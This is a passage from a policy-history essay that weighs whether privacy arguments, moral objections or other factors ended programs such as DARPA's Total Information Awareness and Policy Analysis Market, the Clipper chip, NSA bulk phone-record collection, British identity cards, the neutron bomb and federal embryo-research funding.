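Hanson thinks the critics misjudged the market. He told Nextgov, in *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), that "there was no intention of trading in individual terrorist attacks". In his archive, he explains that Net Exchange's president had put the assassination and the missile attack in the faint background of a sample screen as colorful examples. Nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the most offensive parts, and DARPA did not defend itself.

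Looney also finds the criticism somewhat unfair. He argues that the bets would have been too small for terrorists to make much money, and that they could already profit from their attacks by betting against airline shares. He is less sure that the market would have produced good intelligence. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investors sold shares in the company that made its booster rockets, but the suspected cause was later the insulation on a fuel tank made by another company.

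Hanson's defense answers only part of the moral complaint. The June paper lists "deaths from terrorism" and "U.S. military deaths" among the quantities that traders would bet on. It also says traders could nominate special events, which the operators would approve or reject. Wyden and Dorgan were therefore wrong to present bets on particular attacks as the market's purpose, but they were right that some traders would have made money when more Americans died than others had expected. Someone who thinks it wrong to profit from such deaths would have objected to the real design too. Congress might still have decided differently after hearing what the market was for.

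### The September bill

House and Senate negotiators adopted the Senate's position on Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) in the *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003), which settled the defense spending bill for fiscal year 2004. They barred any part of the federal government from spending money on the project or "any successor program", and they directed that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately". DARPA could continue a few of the office's projects, on detecting biological attacks, wargaming, and processing foreign speech and text.

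The earlier votes look overwhelming, as do the final ones. The American Booksellers Association, which followed the privacy fight, recorded the votes on the February package. ProPublica recorded the July votes, and Voteview recorded the September votes.

| Date in 2003 | Chamber | What the bill did about TIA | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | House | Required a report; limited use | 338 | 83 |
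| February 13 | Senate | Required a report; limited use | 76 | 20 |
| July 8 | House | Kept the research; limited use | 399 | 19 |
| July 17 | Senate | Ended the funding | 95 | 0 |
| September 24 | House | Ended the funding and closed the office | 407 | 15 |
| September 25 | Senate | Ended the funding and closed the office | 95 | 0 |

The House voted 399 to 19 for a bill that let TIA continue and, eleven weeks later, 407 to 15 for a bill that ended it. Few members can have changed their minds about data mining that completely over the summer. They were voting on a bill that provided $368 billion for the armed forces during a war, and DARPA's request for the office's programs was less than 0.05 percent of that. Members had good reason to vote yes whatever they thought of TIA.

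None of the votes in the table was on TIA alone, so we cannot count how many members the privacy argument persuaded. EPIC reported in July that the Senate had "voted unanimously to block funding", but senators had voted on the whole defense bill. The Senate adopted Wyden's January amendment by unanimous consent, which means only that no senator objected.

Evidence about individuals suggests that Republican support was essential. Republicans controlled both chambers, and according to Wyden, Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, backed the provision that closed the whole program. Stewart Baker, a lawyer who thought the country would need technologies like TIA, told a conference that week that on such programs "the Democrats provide the noise, and the Republicans provide the votes".

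### What survived

The same clause that ended TIA let part of its work continue. The negotiators made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence about terrorism, and funded them through the intelligence budget, with the details in a classified annex. Agencies could use the tools only for military operations abroad or for intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Wyden's office told the public in a press release, *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), that the intelligence agencies could still use technology developed under TIA.

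In 2006 the National Journal, a Washington magazine, reported that much of the research had moved from DARPA to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, repeated this finding in 2008. Managers had renamed key projects, apparently to conceal them, but the funding had remained intact, often under the same contracts. The evidence comes from the magazine's documents and intelligence sources. The annex is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether every renamed project fell within the exception Congress wrote.

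The council thought Congress's vote had made oversight worse by driving the Pentagon's data mining out of public sight, freeing it from earlier legal restrictions and weakening the debate about what the limits should be. The claim about restrictions is slightly overstated, because Congress did restrict who could be a target of the surviving tools. But Wyden's rules on reports and approval were in a spending law that, as CBS News noted, expired on October 1. The House's version would have kept TIA at DARPA, in public, and banned its use against Americans at home unless Congress approved. The Senate's version prevailed, so Wyden got the termination he wanted, but it ended a public program that he had been able to question.

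TIA's research on protecting privacy ended with the rest of the program. DARPA had been paying researchers at the PARC laboratory in California to develop a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between an analyst and a private database, answer questions without revealing who was in the records, and log every search. Other agencies went on mining data without the device. EPIC's archive describes a 2004 study in which the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, identified almost 200 data-mining projects that federal agencies were running or planning.

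The market had no other agency to move to. Hanson says the team chose to open it to the public partly because no single agency was strongly interested in collaborating. The TIA researchers, by contrast, were already working with the Army's intelligence staff and talking to the FBI. This may explain the projects' different endings better than the difference between a privacy argument and a moral one, since a project is easier to move when another agency wants it.

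The content of the arguments mattered too. Almost all of TIA's critics in Congress were defending the privacy of Americans. Grassley called his amendment a compromise because it would let researchers keep developing TIA to track foreign terrorists. An agency could therefore meet the objection by using the same software on foreigners. The market's designers could not make a similar change, because Wyden and Dorgan objected to the betting itself, whoever did it and whichever country it concerned.

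### Privacy, shock or Poindexter

Poindexter's reputation helped the opponents. Wyden said that putting him in charge had "raised the bar" on privacy, and the ACLU used his record from its first statements. But he ran the office that housed both projects, so his reputation cannot explain why one lasted a day after opponents began attacking it and the other lasted ten months. He had resigned by mid-August. If he had been the main objection, his departure should have made it easier to keep the office, but the negotiators closed it about six weeks later.

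Moral shock is the best explanation for the market's end. The Pentagon dropped it overnight, before Congress could vote, even though the money involved was trivial by Pentagon standards. Still, the market was easy to give up. It had few defenders and employed few people, and the Senate had already voted to cut the following year's funding for the whole office that ran it. If the House had agreed, the market would have ended that autumn anyway because of a dispute over another project's databases.

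It is harder to say whether the scandal over the market also ended TIA. In a September press release, Wyden said the controversy had increased concern about the rest of the program, and he told Government Executive that it gave him another reason to keep pressing. The House's negotiators changed their position between July and September, and the scandal is the obvious explanation, but they may simply have traded TIA for something they wanted more in a very large bill.

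The list of projects they spared looks more like the work of people worried about privacy. According to Wyden's office, none of those projects involved data mining, although the Congressional Research Service had noted privacy concerns about the one for detecting biological attacks. The political scientist Priscilla Regan found that privacy has often been a weak argument in Congress. Here it persuaded one chamber, but the other agreed only after a scandal about gambling.

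## When has the privacy argument stopped a surveillance program?

Privacy objections have stopped several surveillance programs, but opponents usually had help beyond the privacy argument, and agencies often rebuilt the programs in a different form. Priscilla Regan, the political scientist who found privacy a weak argument in Congress, explains why opponents need that help.

### Why privacy tends to lose

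In *Legislating Privacy*, Regan (1995) traces decades of congressional debate over computerized databases, wiretapping and polygraph (lie detector) tests. She concludes that in all three areas Congress passed compromises that favored the organizations with a stake in the new technology.

Regan's explanation starts with the usual meaning of privacy in American political debates, an individual's right to control access to themselves and to information about themselves. According to *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, a 1986 chapter by Congress's technology advisers, Congress based the Privacy Act of 1974 on a similar definition by the scholar Alan Westin. A right like this gets attention quickly but helps much less once legislators start drafting a law. People disagree about what is private, and no individual right is absolute, so legislators weigh privacy against catching fraud,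 enforcing the law and defending the country. Regan thinks civil rights had more political force because people claimed them as members of a group.

Legislators also have little to gain from passing privacy laws. Such a law usually benefits everyone a little and burdens a few agencies or companies, which gives them more reason to lobby. The National Research Council's *The Politics of Privacy Policy in the United States* (2007) cites Regan's finding that members of Congress do not expect privacy to win them votes, and that the major bills passed before 1992 had been under discussion for years or even decades. Scandals can speed up legislation. In 1988, after a newspaper published the titles that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented, Congress banned video stores from disclosing rental records, although medical records had no comparable federal protection at the time.

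Regan lists 13 federal privacy laws from 1968 to 1991, and none of them ended a federal surveillance program. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set procedures for wiretapping spies, and a 1988 law made agencies sign agreements before comparing their computer files. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, also from 1988, came closest to a ban, but it applies to private employers, so government agencies can still test their own staff.

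Regan's remedy is to argue for privacy as something society needs. She set out three reasons in her book and applied them to the internet four years later in *Privacy as a Common Good in the Digital World* (1999). There she calls privacy a common value because nearly everyone wants some of it, and a public value because people will not discuss politics freely if they think someone is monitoring them. She calls it a collective value because technology makes it hard for one person to have privacy unless everyone has a minimum amount, much as one person in a city can't have clean air unless everyone does. She expected different groups to join the effort to protect privacy if legislators thought of it this way.

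In a later chapter looking back on the book, Regan repeats that the individual right was a poor basis for policy. She is also not optimistic about how privacy policy gets made. In *Pathways to Information Privacy Policy*, Regan (2020) considers four routes by which a policy can become law: bargaining among interest groups, party conflict, expert advice and symbolic appeals. She concludes that privacy policy has not taken the expert route and is unlikely to.

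Regan's evidence is mostly about laws that regulate a technology. Stopping a program may be easier, because its opponents do not have to define privacy or design a system of rights.

### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles asked the federal government to set up a center for its statistical records. Agencies kept the records on thousands of computer tapes and millions of punched cards, in formats that researchers could rarely combine. A consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, endorsed the idea that year, and a task force led by the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed it in 1966.

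Representative Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held hearings in July 1966, and Senator Edward Long of Missouri pursued the subject in the Senate. The economists said they wanted statistics and had no interest in individuals. But to find out how training affects earnings, for example, the center would have to match each person's school and tax records, which required keeping a name or number attached to each record. Anyone with access could then use the statistical file as a dossier. Supporters thought the law could keep the two uses apart, but critics did not want to rely on the good behavior of every future administration.

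In 1968 Gallagher's committee advised the government not to create a data bank until it could guarantee privacy, and the Bureau of the Budget dropped the plan. Congress never held a roll call vote on the plan.

Of the American cases here, this one comes closest to a victory for privacy alone. The center would have been cheap, its supporters said it would save money by ending duplication, and no industry stood to lose from it. But only a few economists and budget officials wanted it, and nobody depended on it, since it had not yet created the contracts and jobs that, according to Cohen and Noll, keep programs alive.

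The privacy argument stopped a data center meant for research, but it did much less to stop later record-sharing that officials justified as a way to save money. Paul Baran, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned Gallagher's subcommittee that agencies could get much the same result by connecting their separate computers, without anyone deciding to build a data center. In 1977 the welfare department began comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees who were collecting benefits improperly. Regan counted seven bills between 1974 and 1984 that explicitly gave up some privacy for expected gains in efficiency, according to the National Research Council. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share their unclassified records with one another to find waste and fraud.

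### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government would split between two agencies. The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key and also sent out an encrypted copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the chip's secret key, use them to decrypt the temporary key, and listen to the call.

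Using the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying it in large numbers. Civil liberties groups organized petitions, and William Safire, the columnist who later attacked Total Information Awareness, wrote against it. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip. When the government asked for comments on making it a federal standard, it received about 320, and only two were favorable. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

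American software companies objected for commercial reasons. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so companies either sold weak products abroad or made two versions. They also doubted that a foreign bank would buy a phone if the US government held the keys. Representative Maria Cantwell, a Democrat whose district in Washington State included Microsoft, proposed a bill to loosen the export rules. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to her that the administration would look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks, and she dropped her bill. Because Gore was responding to the export bill, his letter is fairly good evidence that commercial objections moved the administration when privacy objections had not.

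At about the same time, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the coded copy of the key in less than an hour and so have strong encryption that the police could not open. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and by 1996 officials had moved on to schemes in which private companies would store the keys. Those schemes also failed. By 1999 more than half of the House had signed on to a bill to free encryption exports, and in January 2000 the administration lifted most of the restrictions itself.

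Congress did pass another wiretapping measure in October 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which made telephone companies build their networks so that police could tap them. Privacy groups had objected to this too, but the law authorized $500 million to reimburse the companies and exempted internet services, and both chambers passed it without a recorded vote. The same Congress and administration considered both measures, and both were meant to preserve wiretapping. The clearest difference is that Congress offered to pay the telephone companies, while the software companies expected to lose sales. This supports Regan's view that organized interests decide these fights.

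The NSA kept trying to get into encrypted messages. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a project that included persuading companies to make their products easier to break into. In a sense, the effort had moved from a public proposal that people could reject to a secret project.

### Screening airline passengers

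The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, planned to check every airline passenger with a system called CAPPS II. Passengers would give their name, address, telephone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would estimate whether each person was who they claimed to be. The government would then compare passengers with intelligence records and rate each one green (could board normally), yellow (needed a closer search) or red (could not fly).

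The coalition against it resembled the one against Total Information Awareness. European officials also objected to handing over their citizens' records. In September 2003 JetBlue admitted that it had given an Army contractor the records of about five million passenger trips for a screening study, and passengers sued.

Congress dealt with both programs in the same week. It ended funding for Total Information Awareness but let development of CAPPS II continue. A rider in the homeland security spending bill barred the TSA from using CAPPS II until Congress's auditors had examined it on eight points, including the accuracy of the data, protection against abuse and a way for passengers to challenge mistakes. Legislators were willing to close a research office but apparently did not want to be responsible for weaker airport security two years after the hijackings.

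In February 2004 the auditors reported that the TSA had dealt fully with only one of the eight points, the creation of an oversight board. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, indicated in July that the system was dead, after the government had spent roughly $100 million on it. Privacy advocates had persuaded Congress to set the conditions, but the TSA had also failed to show that the system worked. A reliable system with good safeguards would have met the conditions and gone into airports.

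Within weeks the TSA announced a replacement called Secure Flight. The TSA tested commercial data for this program too, and Congress's auditors found in 2005 that it had collected more than it had told the public. It finally adopted a simpler system, which took over watch-list checks from the airlines and covered all of their passengers by the end of 2010. Opponents had got rid of the commercial data and the color codes, but by 2014 the auditors were reporting that Secure Flight had also begun sorting passengers by risk.

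The end of a related program, Quiet Skies, had more to do with money and party politics than with privacy. Under the program, air marshals secretly followed travelers who were not on any watch list. The Boston Globe revealed it in 2018, and civil liberties groups protested, but it continued for seven more years. Kristi Noem, President Trump's homeland security secretary, ended it in June 2025, saying that it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped an attack, and had served the previous administration's political purposes.

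### Telephone records

Snowden's first published leak, in June 2013, was a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Other companies received similar orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's calls were relevant because analysts might need any of them later.

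An analyst who had a suspicious phone number could look at the numbers it had contacted or been contacted by, then at those numbers' contacts, and then at theirs. If each person has 40 contacts and none of them overlap, the first step reaches 40 people, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000.

Michigan Representatives Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the defense spending bill that would have barred money for collecting the records of anyone not under investigation. The White House objected, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, spent hours briefing members, and the leaders of both parties in the House voted no. The amendment lost by only 12 votes, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favor. Two years later Congress voted by a wide margin to end the bulk collection.

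| Date | Chamber | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 24, 2013 | House | Amash amendment | 205 | 217 |
| May 22, 2014 | House | First USA FREEDOM Act | 303 | 121 |
| November 18, 2014 | Senate | Motion to take up a stronger version (60 needed) | 58 | 42 |
| May 13, 2015 | House | USA FREEDOM Act | 338 | 88 |
| May 23, 2015 | Senate | Motion to take up the House's bill (60 needed) | 57 | 42 |
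| June 2, 2015 | Senate | USA FREEDOM Act | 67 | 32 |

The privacy argument changed little between 2013 and 2015, so something else must explain the 133 extra votes in the House. The most likely explanation is evidence that the program did not work. Officials had first suggested that the NSA's surveillance programs had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it could not find one case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

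President Obama then changed sides. He limited analysts to two steps instead of three, and in March 2014 he proposed leaving the records with the telephone companies. His attorney general and his director of national intelligence later endorsed a reform bill in the Senate. Members who had voted against the Amash amendment out of respect for the intelligence agencies could now vote for reform for the same reason.

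The USA FREEDOM Act also changed less than Amash's amendment, which would have cut off the program's funding and put nothing in its place. Under the Act, the government could still get records within two steps of a suspicious number, but it had to request them from phone companies with a court's approval. Amash voted against the Act in 2015 because he thought it was too weak. Google, Microsoft, Apple and other technology companies had campaigned for limits on surveillance since late 2013 because they worried that foreign customers no longer trusted them.

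Finally, Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and a federal appeals court had ruled on May 7 that it had never authorized the program. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, wanted to renew the law unchanged, but the House would not agree, so blocking the reform bill meant losing the whole power. Amash had needed a majority to stop the program in 2013, but with the law expiring, its defenders now needed a majority to keep it. Reformers gained ten senators between May 23 and June 2, probably because the law had lapsed in the meantime rather than because of anything the senators had learned about privacy in those ten days.

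The narrower program also did badly. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive, and it stopped collecting records in early 2019. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The program's legal authority expired that March. Privacy objections had forced the redesign, but the NSA dropped the new program because it was unreliable and nearly useless.

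### British identity cards

Tony Blair's Labour government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006, mainly on the grounds that cards would help against terrorism, illegal immigration and fraud. The act also created a National Identity Register, a database that could hold about 50 kinds of information on each resident, including fingerprints. Researchers at the London School of Economics had estimated in 2005 that the scheme would cost between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion over ten years, while the government's figure was £5.8 billion.

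A campaign called NO2ID attacked the UK's National Identity Register as a way for the state to follow people through their lives, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took up the cause. In November 2007 the tax office lost two discs with the personal details of 25 million people, which made it harder for the government to persuade the public to trust it with a much larger database. In 2009 Labour gave up on making citizens hold an identity card.

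After the 2010 election the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition, and their first bill abolished identity cards. The government destroyed the register in early 2011. Ministers cited both civil liberties and waste. But they expected to save only about £86 million over four years, because card fees would have covered much of the scheme's future cost, and the government was borrowing roughly £150 billion a year. The small saving suggests that liberty mattered more to the coalition than money, though the argument about cost had helped to make the scheme unpopular.

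When Britain scrapped its national identity cards, it kept biometric permits for many foreign residents. In 2003, American negotiators had similarly closed Total Information Awareness but let agencies use its tools on foreigners. In both countries, the privacy argument protected citizens more than foreigners.

In September 2025 another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that would become compulsory for proving the right to work by the end of the Parliament. He presented it as a measure against illegal employment. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. Polls by More in Common showed support exceeding opposition by 35 points early that summer, but opposition exceeding support by 14 points after the announcement. In January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory part. Employers would still have to check workers' status digitally, but workers could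 use other documents, such as a passport. The digital ID survived as an optional service.

### Distrust of those in office

Privacy arguments succeed at some times and not at others partly because many people's concern for privacy seems to depend on which party holds the presidency. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, the Pew Research Center found that 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats considered the NSA's surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats did. The questions described different programs, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a difference in wording does not easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

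Distrust of the party in power helps to form coalitions against surveillance, but it also makes them unreliable, because some members will lose interest when their own party takes over. The 94 Republicans who voted for Amash's amendment included some who distrusted Obama and others who distrusted the NSA under any president. The British campaign against identity cards lasted because both opposition parties had promised repeal and then won power together.

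Regan's theory fits Clipper best, since an organized industry lost money and the government retreated. It fits the National Data Center poorly, though her idea that privacy has collective value may fit better. The data center, the telephone records program and the British register each covered almost everyone, and nobody could protect themselves by behaving well or choosing another supplier. Opponents of these programs rarely used Regan's vocabulary, but they did not have to persuade voters that other people's privacy mattered, because the voters' own records were in the databases. By contrast, Congress renewed Section 702, which officially targets only foreigners abroad, several times despite similar objections.

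## When has moral objection stopped a program?

The Pentagon dropped the Policy Analysis Market a day after two senators called it immoral. Few moral objections work that fast. Congress kept funding the neutron bomb through a year of international outrage, but since 1996 it has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos, usually with little public argument. A moral ban seems to last when an organized group defends it every year. Strength of feeling does not explain why Congress funded the bomb but not the embryo research.

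### Morality policy

Political scientists such as Christopher Mooney use the term "morality policy" for disputes in which at least one side believes that a basic principle is at stake. Abortion and the death penalty are the usual examples. According to the theory, the public joins these disputes readily because people don't need technical knowledge to have an opinion. Compromise is hard because someone who thinks a practice is murder will not accept merely reducing it, whereas a dispute over a weapon's price can be settled by buying fewer.

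Mucciaroni (2011), in *Are Debates about "Morality Policy" Really about Morality?*, doubts that there is a separate category of this kind. He argues that morality is a strategy for framing an issue, which politicians can adopt or avoid on almost any subject. Even opponents of gay rights, he found, concentrated on practical arguments, according to a summary by Ferraiolo, in *Is State Gambling Policy "Morality Policy"?*

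*Framing Morality Policy Issues*, by Mucciaroni, Ferraiolo and Rubado, examines state legislators' debates on 26 proposals to restrict abortion. Legislators on both sides often argued about the consequences for women. They used strongly moral language mainly when their opponents did, and more often over outright bans than over smaller restrictions. *The Politics of Gay and Lesbian Rights*, Haider-Markel and Meier's comparison of the 50 states, found that gay rights politics looked like ordinary interest-group bargaining when the issue drew little public attention.

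Speeches can therefore hide moral opposition, since a member who thinks a program is wrong in itself may talk about safety or cost to avoid offending colleagues. As with privacy and waste, the remedy members ask for is often a better guide to their objections than what they say.

### The neutron bomb

On June 6, 1977, The Washington Post ran a story headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget", referring to the agency that built nuclear weapons. Aquino (2002) treats the story as the start of a year-long controversy. The Nixon and Ford administrations had approved the warhead in secret, and according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, President Carter's new administration did not know the warhead was in the budget it had sent to Congress.

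The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead that released more of its energy as neutron radiation, and less as blast and heat, than other nuclear warheads. The Army wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery shells in Europe, where it expected to face massed Soviet tanks. Neutrons pass through armor, so the warhead could kill tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. Opponents described it as a bomb that killed people and spared buildings. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat in West Germany, called it a symbol of perverted thinking.

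The description was accurate, but it left out that the neutron warheads were supposed to replace nuclear warheads already in Europe, which would have killed people and destroyed the towns as well. Critics had a better practical argument, that a weapon that did less damage around its target would tempt commanders to use it early, and a conventional war could then become a nuclear one. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* sets out this argument before answering it.

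The moral argument came very close to winning in the Senate. On July 1, after two hours in closed session, senators rejected by 43 to 42 an amendment that would have removed money for the neutron bomb, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb*. The sponsor, Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, then began a filibuster. Later in July the Senate approved the money but reserved a right for Congress to reverse a decision to produce the weapon, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Carter approves cash for N-bomb*. The House was much less sympathetic to the opponents, and in September it voted 297 to 109 against banning funds for producing or researching the bomb, Voteview records.

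Carter had the money to produce enhanced radiation weapons, but on April 7, 1978, he announced that he would defer production. He said his final decision would depend partly on whether the Soviet Union showed restraint. He also ordered the Pentagon to modernize the missile warhead and the artillery shell in a way that left room for the neutron components (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

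Historians have often attributed Carter's decision to his conscience or to European reluctance to host the warheads. Viola (2015) uses declassified papers to dispute both explanations and concludes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. The moral argument still had some influence on this account, because much of the political disadvantage came from the description of the weapon as a bomb that killed people and left buildings intact, whatever Carter himself felt about it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that the president dreaded being remembered for such a bomb.

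Carter's reluctance helped opponents of the neutron bomb only while he was in office. In May 1978 the House voted 306 to 90 against removing the president's discretion to start production, according to Voteview, and the opponents had 19 fewer votes than in September. The next month the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Carter to stockpile the components, according to NZPA's *Neutron bomb support*. President Reagan went ahead with production in 1981 but kept the finished weapons in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. The outcry probably kept the weapons out of Europe, but it did not stop the program.

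### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological warfare, ending a weapons program that many people found repulsive. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The program was well established. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah, and American capabilities that were advanced by the late 1960s.

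Public revulsion helped bring US policy on chemical and biological weapons into question. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after the Army tested nerve gas, and the accident drew attention to biological weapons as well as chemical ones. Representative Richard McCarthy, a New York Democrat, began asking what the policy was. In April 1969 The New York Times complained in an editorial, summarized in CBW Events, that outsiders had been unable since 1964 to work out how much the government was spending on these weapons, because the Pentagon had scattered the money through its budget under uninformative labels. The administration ordered a full review in May.

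Nixon gave a moral reason in his announcement, warning of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had a military reason. William Safire, then one of his speechwriters, recalled Nixon saying in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germ weapons as a deterrent.

Officials also implied that germ weapons were of little use in war, which was partly misleading. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article suggests that planners feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and that Nixon wanted to persuade them not to bother. It adds that he was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. On this reading, the case for giving up germ weapons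 rested largely on security.

Critics of biological weapons attacked chemical weapons at the same time, but Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. He kept the stockpile and exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Revulsion was enough to end a weapon that the country thought it could do without, but it at most restricted weapons that the armed forces had a use for.

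The end of the biological program was unusually complete. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center, and a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons internationally. But Senate investigators found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after signing the treaty.

### A ban on paying for embryo research

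In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, recommended paying for some research on human embryos. President Clinton ruled out funding the creation of embryos for research, but not studies of those left over from fertility treatment. Republicans had just won control of Congress, and in January 1996 it passed a broader ban. A rider by Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi barred the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has included it in the department's annual spending law ever since.

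The Dickey-Wicker rider does not fit the theory of morality policy very well, because Congress found a compromise on a question of first principle by turning it into a question about taxpayers' money. People who believe that destroying an embryo is killing a human being accepted a law that denies funding for the destruction but leaves it legal. People who saw nothing wrong with the research could accept the law because private laboratories could continue the work.

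An argument about what the money could fund began almost immediately. In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin announced that he had used private funds to derive stem cells from human embryos. These cells can multiply indefinitely in a dish and turn into almost any tissue, so scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged nerves or insulin-producing cells. Deriving them destroys the embryo, but other scientists can then work on the resulting line of cells for years without using another embryo.

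Two months later, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised NIH that the rider did not cover the cells. The rider defines an embryo as an organism, and a stem cell is not one. Under her reading, private money could pay for destroying the embryo and federal money for the research that followed. Later presidents kept her distinction and disagreed only about which cells qualified. Federal policy changed several times, though the text of the rider barely changed.

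| Date | Decision | What federal money could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Congress adopts the Dickey-Wicker rider | No research that creates or destroys embryos |
| 1999–2000 | Clinton's health department exempts stem cells | Work on lines that others had derived without federal money |
| August 2001 | President Bush sets a cutoff date | Work on lines that already existed on that date |
| 2009 | President Obama removes the cutoff | Work on approved lines from donated surplus embryos |
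| January 2026 | NIH pauses new approvals | Work on lines that NIH had already approved |

Bush made the first actual grants possible, but only for research on existing stem cell lines (Johnson and Williams, 2006, *Stem Cell Research*). He reasoned that the embryos used to create those lines had already been destroyed, so funding the research would not encourage anyone to destroy more. Scientists complained that many of the eligible lines were unusable or unsuitable for patients.

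Obama lifted the restriction by executive order on March 9, 2009. Two days later he signed a spending law that contained the Dickey-Wicker rider. Opponents sued, arguing that work on stem cells was part of research that destroyed embryos, and in 2010 a judge briefly stopped the funding. The appeals court disagreed, partly because Congress had reenacted the rider every year knowing that the department was funding stem-cell work. The ban's supporters had therefore helped make the exception legal by renewing the ban unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) reported that 200 lines had been approved by that January, but that federal money still could not pay for deriving new ones.

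### Cures as a rival moral case

Unlike opponents of the neutron bomb, who faced a military argument, opponents of stem-cell research faced a moral one. Dying patients thought it immoral for clinics to discard surplus embryos when the cells might save lives. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, supported the research, as did the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a Republican who opposed abortion, argued that life begins in the womb and not in a refrigerator. His argument let other anti-abortion legislators vote for the research without abandoning their principles.

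In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years, with priority for work that the federal government would not fund. This was migration, in the sense used earlier, from federal to state funding. In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to fund research on newer stem-cell lines, and the Senate passed the bill 63 to 37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed it the next day, his first veto as president. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and Bush vetoed that too.

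On the day of his 2006 veto, Bush signed a law against "fetus farming", which is starting a pregnancy to harvest tissue from it. Both chambers had passed it unanimously. Nobody was known to be doing this, so the ban took nothing away from any patient or laboratory. Cohen and Noll argue that a program is easiest to stop before anyone's job depends on it, and it also seems easier to stop before patients are counting on it for a cure.

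The cure argument weakened when scientists found a substitute. In 2007 researchers showed they could turn ordinary adult human cells into cells very similar to embryonic ones. Opponents of embryo research could now say that following their principles would do patients little harm. In January 2026, NIH said it would stop approving new embryonic cell lines while it considered whether scientists still needed them (NIH 2026). It had 503 approved lines, had added none since December 2023, and was spending more each year on the adult-cell alternative. NIH had just ended its support for research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, which it said 77 projects had used in fiscal year 2024.

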